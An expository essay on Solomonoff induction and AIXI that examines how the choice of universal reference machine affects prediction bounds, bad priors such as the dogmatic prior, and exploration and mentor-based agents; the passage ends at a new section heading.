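Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, argued for going beyond ordinary computation with a thought experiment. Aliens visit Earth and offer to sell halting oracles, boxes that tell whether any given program will ever halt, which no ordinary computer can do. Scientists test a sample box in every way they can think of, and it passes every time. But an artificial intelligence that protects Earth from fraud reasons by the universal distribution, which gives halting oracles probability zero. It therefore attributes every correct answer to chance and forbids the sale. Dai took this to show that the universal distribution doesn't fully capture our intuitive notion of induction, since people would eventually believe in the box.

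One of the replies suggested that the box might solve the halting problem only for programs up to some size S, a hypothesis with positive probability. Dai estimated this probability at about 2^(−S), because solving the problem up to size S is equivalent to knowing the first S digits of Ω. This may be a smaller handicap than it appears. There are up to about 2^S programs of that size, so a hypothesis penalized by twenty bits can supply as many as a million correct answers, and a forecaster that was given the answers in order would soon predict most of them. But a buyer also wants to know how far to trust the box on harder questions. However large S is, if the box has worked for every program up to size S, the universal distribution gives only about a 2^(−100) chance that it will work up to size S + 100, while a person who had seen it succeed so often would be far more confident.

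Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the mailing list, objected that a finite mind could not use any evidence to distinguish an uncomputable device from one that merely exceeds the mind's own resources. This is a fair reply to the claim about probability zero, but it is weaker against the figure of 2^(−100), which concerns finite tests on both sides.

An enumerable output machine would remove this difficulty. It can start by answering "never halts" for every program and correct an answer if its program halts. If 0 stands for "never halts" and 1 for "halts", the output only moves forwards in alphabetical order, so the oracle's complete list of answers has a short program and a positive weight. But Dai had anticipated such a change. Whatever type of computer we choose, the measure based on it gives weight zero to devices that solve the halting problem for that type, and aliens could arrive with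 such a device.

Dai's alternative was the set theoretic universal measure, which replaces programs with descriptions in the language of a formal set theory. If the language has n symbols, a description of l symbols adds n^(−l) to the weight of the object it describes. In a language with 20 symbols, a ten-symbol description adds 20^(−10), or about 10^(−13). Like programs, the descriptions must be self-delimiting for the total to stay finite. Set theory can define halting, so halting oracles get a positive weight. But Dai noticed that the measure gives weight zero to a device that could decide the truth of every set-theoretic statement, because such a device has no finite description in the theory.

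Finney asked Dai whether the measure was well defined. We can run a random program on a universal machine and see what it outputs, but there is no obvious mechanical way to do the same with descriptions in set theory.

The formula is also sensitive to trivial changes in the language. If we add a 21st symbol and never use it, the weight of an object whose only description has ten symbols falls by a factor of about 1.6, and the weight of one whose only description has a thousand symbols falls by about 10^21. No constant bounds this factor, so the measure as it stands has no invariance theorem. A better encoding might fix this, but it would be another choice.

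| Measure | What it favours | What gets weight zero | Effect of changing the machine or language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal distribution | short programs | any single endless history that no program prints | at most a constant factor |
| S_Fast | short, fast programs; length counts twice | every endless history | a constant factor if the slowdown is constant; otherwise it can grow with running time |
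| S_Kt | short, fast programs; length counts once | every endless history | as for S_Fast |
| Enumerable output machines | short programs that may revise upwards | histories that need free revision | at most a constant factor within the class |
| General machines | short programs whose output settles | histories that no program settles on | at most a constant factor within the class |
| Set theoretic measure | short definitions in set theory | objects with no finite definition in the theory | no constant bound |

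Finney responded to the aliens by keeping the universal distribution and concluding that they must be cheating. In the same thread as Dai, Finney called the arbitrary choice of machine a "major flaw" but thought that oracles would make the problem "infinitely worse", since there is no natural place to stop adding stronger ones. This is a reason to prefer ordinary computation if the aim is to single out one measure. It gives no evidence that worlds with oracles don't exist, and an agent that assigns them zero weight will ignore them however much is at stake in them.

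Dai drew a different conclusion in two messages from 2007, reprinted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Dai still wanted the weights to cover mathematics beyond computation, but set theory brings back the original problem, because there are many formal set theories and no obvious reason to prefer one. Dai stopped looking for a single objective measure and suggested that the weights could express how much an agent cares about each outcome.

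## What the invariance theorem secures for prediction

Two forecasters who start with different machines will usually come to agree as they see more of the same data, whereas an agent that never updates keeps its initial weights. Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits the total error either forecaster can make, and it is the main reason for regarding the choice of machine as a minor matter.

### A limit on total error

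Suppose a program of ℓ bits prints an endless sequence, and a forecaster who doesn't know the program predicts each bit with M. The probability M gives to the first n bits is the product of the probabilities it gave to each bit in turn. This product never falls below 2^(−ℓ), because the program alone contributes that much. If the forecaster always guesses the more probable bit, then whenever a guess is wrong, the bit that occurred had a probability of at most 1/2, so the product at least halves. It can't halve more than ℓ times, so the forecaster makes at most ℓ mistakes over the whole sequence.

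If the source is random, even a forecaster who knows its probabilities will make mistakes for ever, so the theorem compares probabilities instead. Let μ be the true source, which must be computable, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for its probabilities. In the form that *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives, the theorem is

Σ E[(M(0|x) − μ(0|x))²] ≤ K(μ)·(ln 2)/2,

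where x is the data so far, the sum runs over all predictions, and E is the average over the sequences that the source might produce. With a 500-bit source, the total is at most about 173. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to it, so on average the forecaster can be that far off no more than about 17,000 times in an endless sequence.

The theorem follows from dominance, as Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. Apart from a constant factor, M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ))·μ(x) for every string x. The logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is therefore at most K(μ)·ln 2, and so is its average. This average, the relative entropy, splits into one term for each prediction, and each term is at least twice the expected squared error of that prediction. Dividing by two gives the theorem. The argument uses only the fact that M dominates μ, so it works for every universal machine.

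### A hundred bits against a million

Changing the machine adds at most the compiler constant c to K(μ). The bound on total squared error therefore rises by at most c·(ln 2)/2, or about 0.35c. If c is 100 bits, the increase is about 35, or 0.000035 per prediction over a million bits. For a sequence without randomness, the change allows at most 100 more mistakes, or one per ten thousand predictions.

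We can also compare two forecasters without assuming anything about the source. Let a forecaster's loss on each bit be −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so that a forecaster that always gives 1/2 loses one bit per prediction. The total loss on a string x is then −log₂ M(x). Since M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c)·M_V(x), U's total loss exceeds V's by at most c bits on every sequence, including sequences that no computable source would produce. This is a case of what Sterkenburg calls the optimality of mixtures, which means that a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most a constant. If c is 100 bits, then over a million observations U's excess loss averages at most 0.0001 bits per prediction.

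McQueen and Müller show how strong this kind of agreement is by comparing a fair coin with a biased one. If the biased coin lands heads 51% of the time, the ratio between the two coins' probabilities for a run of heads grows by 2% with every toss, so it passes 2^100 after about 3,500 heads and keeps growing. For two universal machines with 100-bit compilers, the ratio between the probabilities they assign to a string never exceeds 2^100, however long the string is.

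*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) concludes that the choice of machine matters little as long as everyone agrees on a simple one. It proposes a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would choose because they expect others to choose it too. Researchers could still write programs in their favourite languages, but they would have to count the interpreter as part of their background information. Agreeing on a machine in this way would keep the constants small and make results comparable, but it would not give anyone whose forecasts depend on another machine a reason to think those forecasts mistaken.

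### When the errors come

A limit on the total error does not determine when the errors occur. Suppose the program for an endless row of 1s has ten bits on a natural machine. We can alter this machine in the same way as the *Moby-Dick* machine, so that program 0 prints a million 1s followed by 0s forever and every old program gets a leading 1. Suppose also that the true sequence is all 1s, and a forecaster using the altered machine has seen the first million. Program 0 fits this evidence and has weight 1/2. The program for endless 1s also fits, but it now has 11 bits and weight 2^(−11). If we ignore all other programs, the forecaster gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is a 0.

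When a 1 appears instead, it rules out program 0, and the forecasts return to normal. The forecaster has made one mistake, well within the limit of 11. The compiler constants are also small, at one bit in one direction and perhaps a hundred bits in the other, to encode the number one million and some instructions. But the forecaster still made a confident error after a million observations. Hutter writes that total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance".

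For a single prediction, Hutter has only bounds that he calls weak. After n 1s in a row, the probability that M assigns to a 0 is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n this is at most of order 1/n, but it is higher when n has a short description. M therefore assigns the end of the world a higher probability on day 2^20 than on a nearby day whose number has no short description. Hutter thinks this is odd but not absurd, since people did expect software to fail on the first day of 2000. Which numbers have short descriptions depends on the machine, and the altered machine gives one million an extremely short one.

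*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls M's convergence slow as well as fast. The total number of errors is small, but the probability M assigns to the correct bit approaches one more slowly than any computable function. There are always more simple numbers to come, so for any computable function that shrinks to zero, the gap between that probability and one will exceed it at some later point.

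Hutter also gives a bound on future errors that does take account of the data already seen. Its main term is K(μ|x), the length of the shortest program for the source when the data x are available as an extra input. In Hutter's example, the source repeatedly shows the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total error is useless here because it allows almost a million wrong predictions. After one picture, the source is easy to describe given the data, so the new bound allows only a small constant number of errors. But that constant still depends on the machine, and the bound still allows the altered machine's mistake.

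### Bigfoot next door

With little data, predictions based on different machines may not agree at all. Hutter admits that predictions for sequences shorter than typical compilers "can be arbitrary". The proposed remedy is to put all past scientific observations before the new data and predict how the combined string continues. This removes hypotheses that conflict with those observations. For example, if a machine favours worlds in which every house contains a bear, a record of many houses without bears will soon correct its predictions.

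Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, describes a hypothesis that this remedy can't remove. A friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. On some convoluted universal machine, the laws of physics plus "Bigfoot standing next door in this particular moment" is a very short program. The program makes the same predictions as ordinary physics about every room anyone has ever looked into, so none of those observations is evidence against it. Hutter's remedy is meant for "reasonable" machines, and we would need a separate argument to show that this machine is unreasonable.

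Suppose that, on a natural machine, specifying the creature, the room and the moment takes 200 bits beyond those needed for the laws of physics. The odds against Bigfoot are then 2^200 to 1. The friend's machine can make the odds even only if the two compiler constants add up to at least 200 bits, because those constants limit how far the odds can shift. People would not normally call two programming languages wildly different because their emulators were that long, so this limit does not require the friend's machine to be very strange.

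Opening the door would settle the dispute, and the friend's forecast would add one more error to a total that is finite by the theorem. But Matolcsi wants to know whether to open the door, and cannot wait for unlimited evidence. The convergence theorem gives no reason to reject the friend's estimate before the door is opened. This does not show that the estimate is as good as any other, but the reason for rejecting it must come from elsewhere.

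### Convergence or computability

No computer can run the forecasters discussed so far, because M is uncomputable. Defenders of Solomonoff's method usually reply that we can approximate it, for example by limiting the length and running time of the programs. In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that this reply conflicts with the appeal to convergence, and Sterkenburg endorses the point. The approximations that people can use are not guaranteed to converge with one another as the exact predictors do.

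The conflict goes back to a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam, which uses the same construction that ruled out fast approximations to the speed priors. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. Another computable predictor may learn this sequence and fail on a different one, so the two can disagree forever about the same data.

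A crude example shows how the choice of reference machine can affect approximate forecasters. Suppose two forecasters, one using machine U and the other machine V, each consider only programs of up to 1,000 bits that run fast enough, along with the hypothesis that the data are fair coin tosses. The data are the binary digits of π. The shortest sufficiently fast program for π has 950 bits on U and 1,050 on V. The forecaster using U soon predicts every digit. The forecaster using V has no program for π on its list, and once its other programs have failed, it gives each digit a probability of 1/2 forever. With exact forecasters, a difference of 100 bits would have meant at most 100 extra mistakes for this sequence, but here the number of mistakes grows without bound. Raising the length limit to 1,050 bits would fix this case, but the same problem would remain for sequences whose programs are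 just over the new limit.

Requiring all acceptable approximations to treat the same sequences as impossible would restore their convergence, but it would also exclude some patterns before we see any data, because every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Solomonoff's method was supposed to make such exclusions unnecessary. We could instead treat the approximations as tools for estimating an ideal prior that the forecaster holds. But if only computable numbers ever influence the forecasts of a person or a machine, it is hard to see what makes it true that the forecaster holds one uncomputable prior and not another.

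In a March 2026 assessment, Sterkenburg writes that people in the field widely regard the subjectivity in the choice of machine as a main challenge to the theory, and that the invariance theorem is "a long way from" showing that two universal priors make the same predictions. For any two of the exact predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge with each other, although a computable source produces such a sequence with probability zero. The theory justifies all of these predictors by one property, their reliability on every computable source. They all have it equally, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one machine to another.

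Sterkenburg argues that approximating the ideal does not help either, because any computable method counts as an approximation if we may choose the machine and the limits on computation to suit it. We would need an argument for a particular machine, and Sterkenburg suspects that this would amount to defending particular assumptions about the data, of the kind that every practical learning method has to make anyway. The objection seems right about the convergence theorem, but it leaves open whether someone could defend a machine on other grounds.

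### Learned predictors on a new machine

Some researchers train neural networks to approximate universal prediction, using sequences that random programs generate on a chosen universal machine. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the ideal predictor's guarantee still holds when the training is imperfect. They assume that the network's average total loss on the training distribution is at most η bits above the ideal. On sources drawn with the same weights as in training, its total squared error then exceeds the ideal by at most about 0.7η on average.

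Now suppose we draw the test sources with the weights of a different universal machine. Let c be large enough to cover the compiler constants in both directions. Li and Teng show that the average error exceeds that of the ideal predictor for the new machine by at most a quantity of order

c + 4^c·η.

The limit depends on neither the number of predictions nor the particular source, so the guarantee keeps the same form. For an exact predictor, η = 0 and only the first term remains, which grows in proportion to c. The second term is exponential in c, since a source can have up to 4^c times as much weight in the test as in training. If c is 10, 4^c is about a million, and a training error of a millionth of a bit adds a term of order one. If c is 100, keeping the term that small would require a training error of around 10^(−60) bits, which no training procedure could achieve or even measure.

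This is an upper limit, and the actual loss may be much smaller. But Li and Teng also show how a network can fail badly on a single source while its average training loss barely rises. If an opening string has probability 2^(−30) in the training distribution, replacing the network's next million predictions after it with coin tosses adds at most about 0.001 bits to the average training loss, because the opening is so rare. If a source always begins with this string and then continues predictably, the network will guess at random for a million steps. On another machine, this source may have a very short program.

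The same theorem suggests a remedy if we know the second machine in advance. If half of the training data come from each machine, neither machine's weights exceed twice the training weights, so 2 replaces 4^c and the penalty becomes small for both. Including every machine would still leave us with a choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that averaging over all universal machines yields exactly the same class of priors as the ordinary construction. The average is itself the prior of some universal machine, and it depends on the weights we give to the machines in it.

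### Keeping only what every machine agrees on

McQueen and Müller avoid choosing a universal machine by accepting only statistical claims that hold for every universal machine. In the model they discuss, an observer's current state is a string of bits, and the claims concern the bits that come next. We must fix the machine before considering longer and longer strings, because otherwise we could switch at each step to a machine with the latest string built in, and the constants in the invariance theorem would then depend on the string.

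Some substantial claims pass this test. As a run of 1s grows, the chance of another 1 tends to one on every universal machine, including the altered machine above, which goes wrong once and then recovers. If a computable world describes what happens to an observer's string, there is a positive chance on every universal machine that the observer's experiences will come to follow that world's laws, though the size of the chance depends on the machine.

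The rule also answers part of Finney's worry about the coin. If a computable source includes a long series of fair tosses, the forecasts from every machine tend to 1/2 with probability one, so no special "unit" machine is needed. But the rule does not fix the probability of the next toss after any particular history, because for each finite history some universal machines give heads a probability near one and others a probability near zero. The rule supports only claims about sufficiently long strings, and the length required depends on the machine.

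McQueen and Müller compare this with perturbation theory in physics, where calculations are valid only if some quantity is "small" and physicists manage without an exact definition of the word. The comparison is fair if we understand which machines are ordinary, since their constants will then be modest compared with the enormous amount of data in a human observer's state. We can't get that understanding from the rule, because it treats all universal machines alike. McQueen and Müller acknowledge that the model doesn't quite provide concrete numbers for unusual situations, such as waking up as one of many simulated copies. For such cases, they advise picking an algorithmic prior, ideally long before the situation arises, and updating it on everything learned in the meantime.

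## Why the guarantee fails for an agent that acts

A forecaster sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it soon gets evidence against a bad prediction, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its initial weights make an action look disastrous, it will avoid that action and may never discover that the weights were misleading. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied this problem in AIXI, an idealised agent that updates on everything it observes. They found universal machines that make AIXI perform almost as badly as any agent could.

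### AIXI

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 to extend Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. At each step the agent chooses an action, and its environment returns a percept, which is an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability ν(e‖a) of each percept sequence e when the agent takes the action sequence a. A percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones.

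AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it mixes environments in the way that Levin's construction mixes semimeasures:

ξ(e‖a) = Σ w_ν·ν(e‖a).

This is the universal mixture. It depends on the reference machine through the weights w_ν, as in prediction, but the machine now receives the agent's actions as a second input.

The value of a policy π in an environment ν is the average reward that it can expect from now on, with weights that make distant rewards count for less:

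V(π, ν) = E[Σ γ_k·r_k] / Σ γ_k, summed over all steps k from the present.

Here r_k is the reward at step k and γ_k is the weight of that step. A reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1, and a reward of 0 at every step gives a value of 0. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ after every possible history.

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 survey, still describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although it acknowledges that AIXI won't get the highest reward in every environment. AIXI is optimal in this sense on every reference machine, because it maximises that expectation by definition. But an AIXI built on one machine may not have a high expected reward under the prior of another.

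### Buttons that swap at random

The first of Leike and Hutter's bad priors is the indifference prior. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a finite lifetime of m steps, after which rewards no longer count. We start from an ordinary universal machine U and build a new one on which every program begins with m extra bits. The new machine flips the agent's k-th action before passing it to U if the k-th extra bit is 1, and passes it unchanged if the bit is 0.

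Each program on U now has 2^m versions, one for every pattern of swaps, all with the same weight. For example, one program might describe a world in which button 1 gives a reward and button 0 gives nothing. In half of its versions, button 1 gives the reward on the first press, and in the other half button 0 does. If the agent presses 1 and gets the reward, it can rule out the versions that swap its first action. But a separate bit controls the second press, so button 1 will give the next reward in half of the remaining versions and button 0 in the other half.

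The probability of any sequence of percepts over the m steps is therefore the same whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. (With more than two actions, the extra symbols rotate the actions instead of swapping them.)

This machine depends on the agent's lifetime. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the swapping stops after step m. The theorem therefore no longer holds if we keep the machine and lengthen the agent's life. Leike and Hutter compare this with the limit on a forecaster's total mistakes, which guarantees nothing about the first m bits of a sequence if the shortest program for it is longer than m bits.

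### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's second construction can trap an agent permanently. It takes any computable policy π, such as "always press 0", and defines an environment ν that produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 at that step and every later step. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell.

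The dogmatic prior mixes this punishing environment with the ordinary mixture:

ξ' = (1/2)·ν + (ε/2)·ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because every environment that had positive weight in ξ still has some. The theorem states that, on any history in which the agent has followed π so far, AIXI with this prior will take π's next action as long as the ordinary mixture gives π a value above ε.

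Suppose ε is 0.01. The punishing environment then starts with weight 0.5 and the ordinary mixture with weight 0.005, a ratio of 100 to 1. After each percept, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the percept. While the agent follows the policy π, both hypotheses give every percept the same probability, so the ratio stays at 100 to 1 however long it does so. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights remain about 0.9901 and 0.0099.

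The agent uses these weights to compare its actions:

| Action | Value in the punishing environment | Value in the ordinary mixture | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| follow π, with good prospects | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| follow π, with poor prospects | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| depart from π, best possible case | 0 | 1 | 0.0099 |

The last row assumes that the ordinary mixture assigns probability 1 to receiving the maximum reward forever after a departure. Even then, departing has a value of only 0.0099, so the agent stays with its current policy, which has an expected value of 0.011.

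The agent may leave π if its prospects fall below the threshold, since it then has little to lose. One participant in the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* considered using this to stop an agent that keeps printing "I am stupid". Its operators could withhold reward until it tried something else. But the participant warned that if ε is small enough, the operators might never manage to punish the agent consistently, because a cosmic ray could occasionally trigger a reward.

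We can also make the agent follow π for any fixed number of steps by choosing ε small enough. There are only finitely many histories of that length, and the ordinary mixture gives π a positive value after each, so we can set ε below the smallest of these values. If the number of steps is large enough, later rewards add little to the total value. AIXI on this machine therefore gets a value as close as we like to that of π in every environment.

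### Actions not taken

AIXI still forecasts its own behaviour well, but it fails to learn about actions that it doesn't take. On every universal machine, the value it expects from its own policy converges with probability one to the policy's true value. This result, called on-policy convergence, also holds for the dogmatic agent.

Suppose button 0 gives a reward of 0.02 at every step and button 1 gives a reward of 1. An agent with the dogmatic prior for "always press 0" will correctly come to expect 0.02. If its estimate never drops below 0.01 along the way, it will keep pressing 0 and lose 0.98 per step forever. The altered machine that predicted a 0 after a million 1s also made a confident mistake, but the next bit corrected it, whereas the agent would have to press button 1 to be corrected.

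The compiler constants don't limit this loss. At a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine can emulate the ordinary one with a prefix of about seven bits. If a forecaster switched to a machine that could emulate its old one with a seven-bit prefix, its total loss over an endless sequence would rise by at most seven bits. The agent, however, can lose almost the whole reward at every step. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no general invariance theorem of the kind that protects prediction.

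The problem can arise even when the agent's only task is to predict. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each correct bit, and π is a policy that gets exactly every third bit right. The expected reward stays near 1/3, well above the threshold, so a dogmatic AIXI goes on getting two bits in three wrong, even though guessing at random would get half the bits right.

This failure disappears if the agent has a horizon of one step and so cares only about its next reward. It then judges π by the next guess alone. Once it is confident enough that this guess will be wrong, the value of following π falls below the threshold and the agent stops following it. Leike and Hutter remark that such an agent is too "hedonistic" for the threat of hell to deter it. AIXI therefore still works as a predictor with this horizon, but it will never give up a reward now for a larger one later, and AIXI is interesting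 mostly because it can plan.

### Scores that depend on the machine

The universal mixture also provides a measure of intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score of a policy is its value averaged over all environments, using the universal prior as weights:

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν·V(π, ν).

An agent that does well in many simple environments gets a high score. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the score and the agent use the same machine.

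If AIXI is built on one machine and scored on another, it may score close to the minimum. An agent that tries to get as little reward as possible gets the minimum score, and a program can copy this agent for any fixed number of steps from a stored table. We can build a new machine whose dogma is the program's policy. AIXI built on the new machine then behaves almost exactly like the reward minimiser, so its score on the original machine is correspondingly low.

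We can instead keep the agent fixed and change the mixture used to score it. We construct an environment in which the first action of AIXI on an ordinary machine leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. We then give this environment a weight of 0.999 in a new universal mixture. Any policy that begins with the same action as AIXI, including AIXI itself, now scores at most 0.001, while any policy that begins differently scores at least 0.999.

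For any computable policy, including "do nothing", the dogmatic prior also lets us choose a machine on which that policy scores as close to the maximum as we like. If the agent has a finite lifetime, we can choose the machine so that AIXI follows a given policy exactly. The score still ranks agents once we fix a machine, but a claim that one agent is more intelligent than another in this sense is incomplete unless we name the machine.

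Pareto optimality compares policies without using weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal on every machine, but Leike and Hutter proved that, over the class of all computable environments, every other policy is too.

Suppose that a policy σ beats π in this way. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. We can build an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. Here π does better than σ, which contradicts the assumption. The construction needs only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not. With so many environments in the class, each policy has some that favour it, and we can't say that one policy is better without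 deciding how much each environment counts.

### How strange are the bad machines?

One could object that nobody would build an agent on such machines. Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, and their upper bounds on the compiler constants offer one way to test that idea. In the table, K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes the ordinary machine U emulate itself.

| Prior | Bits for the ordinary machine to emulate the bad one | Bits for the bad machine to emulate the ordinary one |
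|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

For a lifetime of a million steps, the indifference machine needs a million bits to emulate the ordinary one. We can exclude the indifference machine by accepting only machines with short emulators in both directions. The same rule excludes dogmatic machines whose policy π takes a very long program to describe.

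But the rule doesn't exclude simple dogmas. In one direction, a threshold of 0.01 requires seven bits, and a threshold of one in a billion requires only 30. In the other direction, the ordinary machine needs an emulator of itself plus short descriptions of the policy and the threshold. "Always press 0" and "do nothing" are among the simplest policies. A machine that makes AIXI useless may therefore be very close to an ordinary one, as measured by emulator length. This standard also assumes an ordinary machine to measure from, so, as Leike and Hutter note, it only moves the choice to that machine.

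Participants in the *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* discussion suggested picking a common programming language, such as C++, without adding anything odd. Two of them shared the instinct that this would avoid the problem, but one added, "that's not a proof". The instinct has some merit. In a common language, a program that rewards every departure from π should be about as long as one that punishes it, so the two possibilities might roughly balance, whereas the dogmatic prior works by putting nearly all the weight on one of them.

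Turning this into a definition of a natural machine is harder, because choosing a machine amounts to choosing prior weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* concludes that a class of universal machines with desirable properties can't allow arbitrary weights on its members. We would therefore have to say which weights are acceptable.

### Exploring anyway

Another response is to change the agent so that it sometimes tries actions that look worse under its current weights. There is reason to do this even when the universal machine is not a bad one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents a theorem by Laurent Orseau that, whatever prior AIXI uses, there is a computable environment in which it permanently falls short of the best policy. The agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and stops exploring, so it never discovers later changes in the environment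 that only exploration would reveal.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but with probability 1/2 that step never comes. Each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. At the start, trying action 1 once and returning to action 0 if it fails has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying, so the agent explores. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that action 1 will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try then has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent returns to action 0 and stops exploring. If action 1 starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent loses half the available reward from then on. This happens even though its prior was not perverse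 and stopping was the right choice given its beliefs.

AIXI can do better if every world in its prior has finitely many states and the agent can always get from any state to any other. If its planning horizon also grows without bound, exploring everything from scratch takes up a vanishing share of that horizon, and AIXI converges to the best policy under any such prior. If the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent in these worlds, because a punishment that outlasts the horizon deters it as much as an eternal one.

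Several agents for the full class of computable environments add exploration explicitly. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, explores in bursts whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that it lowers over time. On every reference machine, the average gap between its value and the best attainable value tends to zero. This property is called weak asymptotic optimality, "weak" because the agent may still do badly on occasional steps.

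In Thompson sampling, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap tends to zero for this method too. With the dogmatic prior and a threshold of 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ordinary mixture. Eventually such a draw will make the agent depart from π, and if hell doesn't follow, the agent rules out the punishing environment.

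Both methods leave open whether the gap itself, not just its average or expectation, can tend to zero with probability one in every computable environment. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows that it can if the agent has a bounded horizon. The paper's agent, Inq, explores more often the more it expects to learn. Under the dogmatic prior, finding out whether the punishing environment is real would yield up to about 0.08 bits of information. That figure doesn't shrink while the agent follows π, because its weights don't change, so the incentive to explore persists until the agent tries something else. The result holds for any prior that gives every environment positive weight and meets a technical condition that keeps the total information to be gained finite.

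So there is a guarantee for acting agents that doesn't depend on the machine, but it only covers doing as well as possible from wherever the agent ends up. An agent in an inescapable trap, where every action gives zero reward, still meets it. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues proved that this danger is unavoidable for any agent that approaches the best value in every computable world. Suppose an agent tries something only ten times. Some computable world matches the real one up to that point but gives the maximum reward forever after an eleventh try. The agent's experience fits this world just as well, and in it the agent would miss the maximum reward forever. To approach the best value in every computable world, an agent must therefore keep trying everything, without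 end. If one of those things has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving a thousand tries is about 0.004%, and that chance falls toward zero as the tries continue.

The agent escapes only if it loses the ability to do the dangerous thing, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The proof assumes that the agent cannot get nearly the maximum reward forever in the real world, but they note that the conclusion holds for existing agents of this kind without that assumption. They therefore consider AIXI's tendency to stop exploring reasonable, since some experiments, such as jumping from a great height to see whether one can fly, can be fatal.

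### Letting someone else explore

The dogmatic agent fails because it lacks data that another policy could supply. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that a Bayesian agent can learn to act optimally from the history of a policy that explored thoroughly enough. An agent could therefore explore for a while and then let AIXI take over, but it can't tell when to switch, because that would require comparing its estimates with the true environment, which it doesn't know.

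Cohen and colleagues therefore designed an agent, Mentee, that hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. In a small simulated world with irreversible mistakes, it outperformed its weak mentor and the agents that explore everything. However, it is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and it relies on the mentor not to do anything disastrous.

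*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses an agent's aversion to the unfamiliar as a safety feature. An agent that considers every conceivable environment can't rule out that some event it has never seen will bring the lowest possible reward from then on, so it has a reason to avoid new situations. Mentors explore for it, and they need only about T^(2/3)·log T of the first T steps, up to a constant factor, so the share of steps spent exploring shrinks to zero as T grows. A strong aversion to the unfamiliar is useful when someone reliable can introduce the agent to what it needs to know, but severely limits the agent otherwise.

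Some researchers have tried to do without a single prior for the dangerous possibilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents on a choice between two arms. In the risky version of the world, the arm more likely to give a reward of 1 may instead give a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents start by assigning the risky version a probability, 0.99 in one experiment and a badly mistaken 0.01 in another. The infra-Bayesian agent treats both versions as possible without assigning either a probability, though it still uses ordinary probabilities for the payoffs within each. This protects it from a bad prior over the two versions. But the approach needs a limited list of possibilities. If the list includes every computable world, each action leads to hell in at least one of them, so the agent can no longer use the worst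 case to choose between actions.

Participants in the *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* discussion disagreed about how much exploration could achieve. One proposed a learning phase in which operators override the agent's controls and make it try many things, so that different universal priors would converge. Another asked about an agent that gave a large weight to a world exactly like ours, except that blowing up the sun would have wonderful results. No safe training could lower that weight. The same participant imagined two physical theories that fit all observations so far, and an experiment that would tell them apart but would destroy the universe if the first theory were true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is beforehand, and therefore on the machine, so a fixed rate of exploration can't settle the question.

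## When an updateless agent's choice depends on the machine

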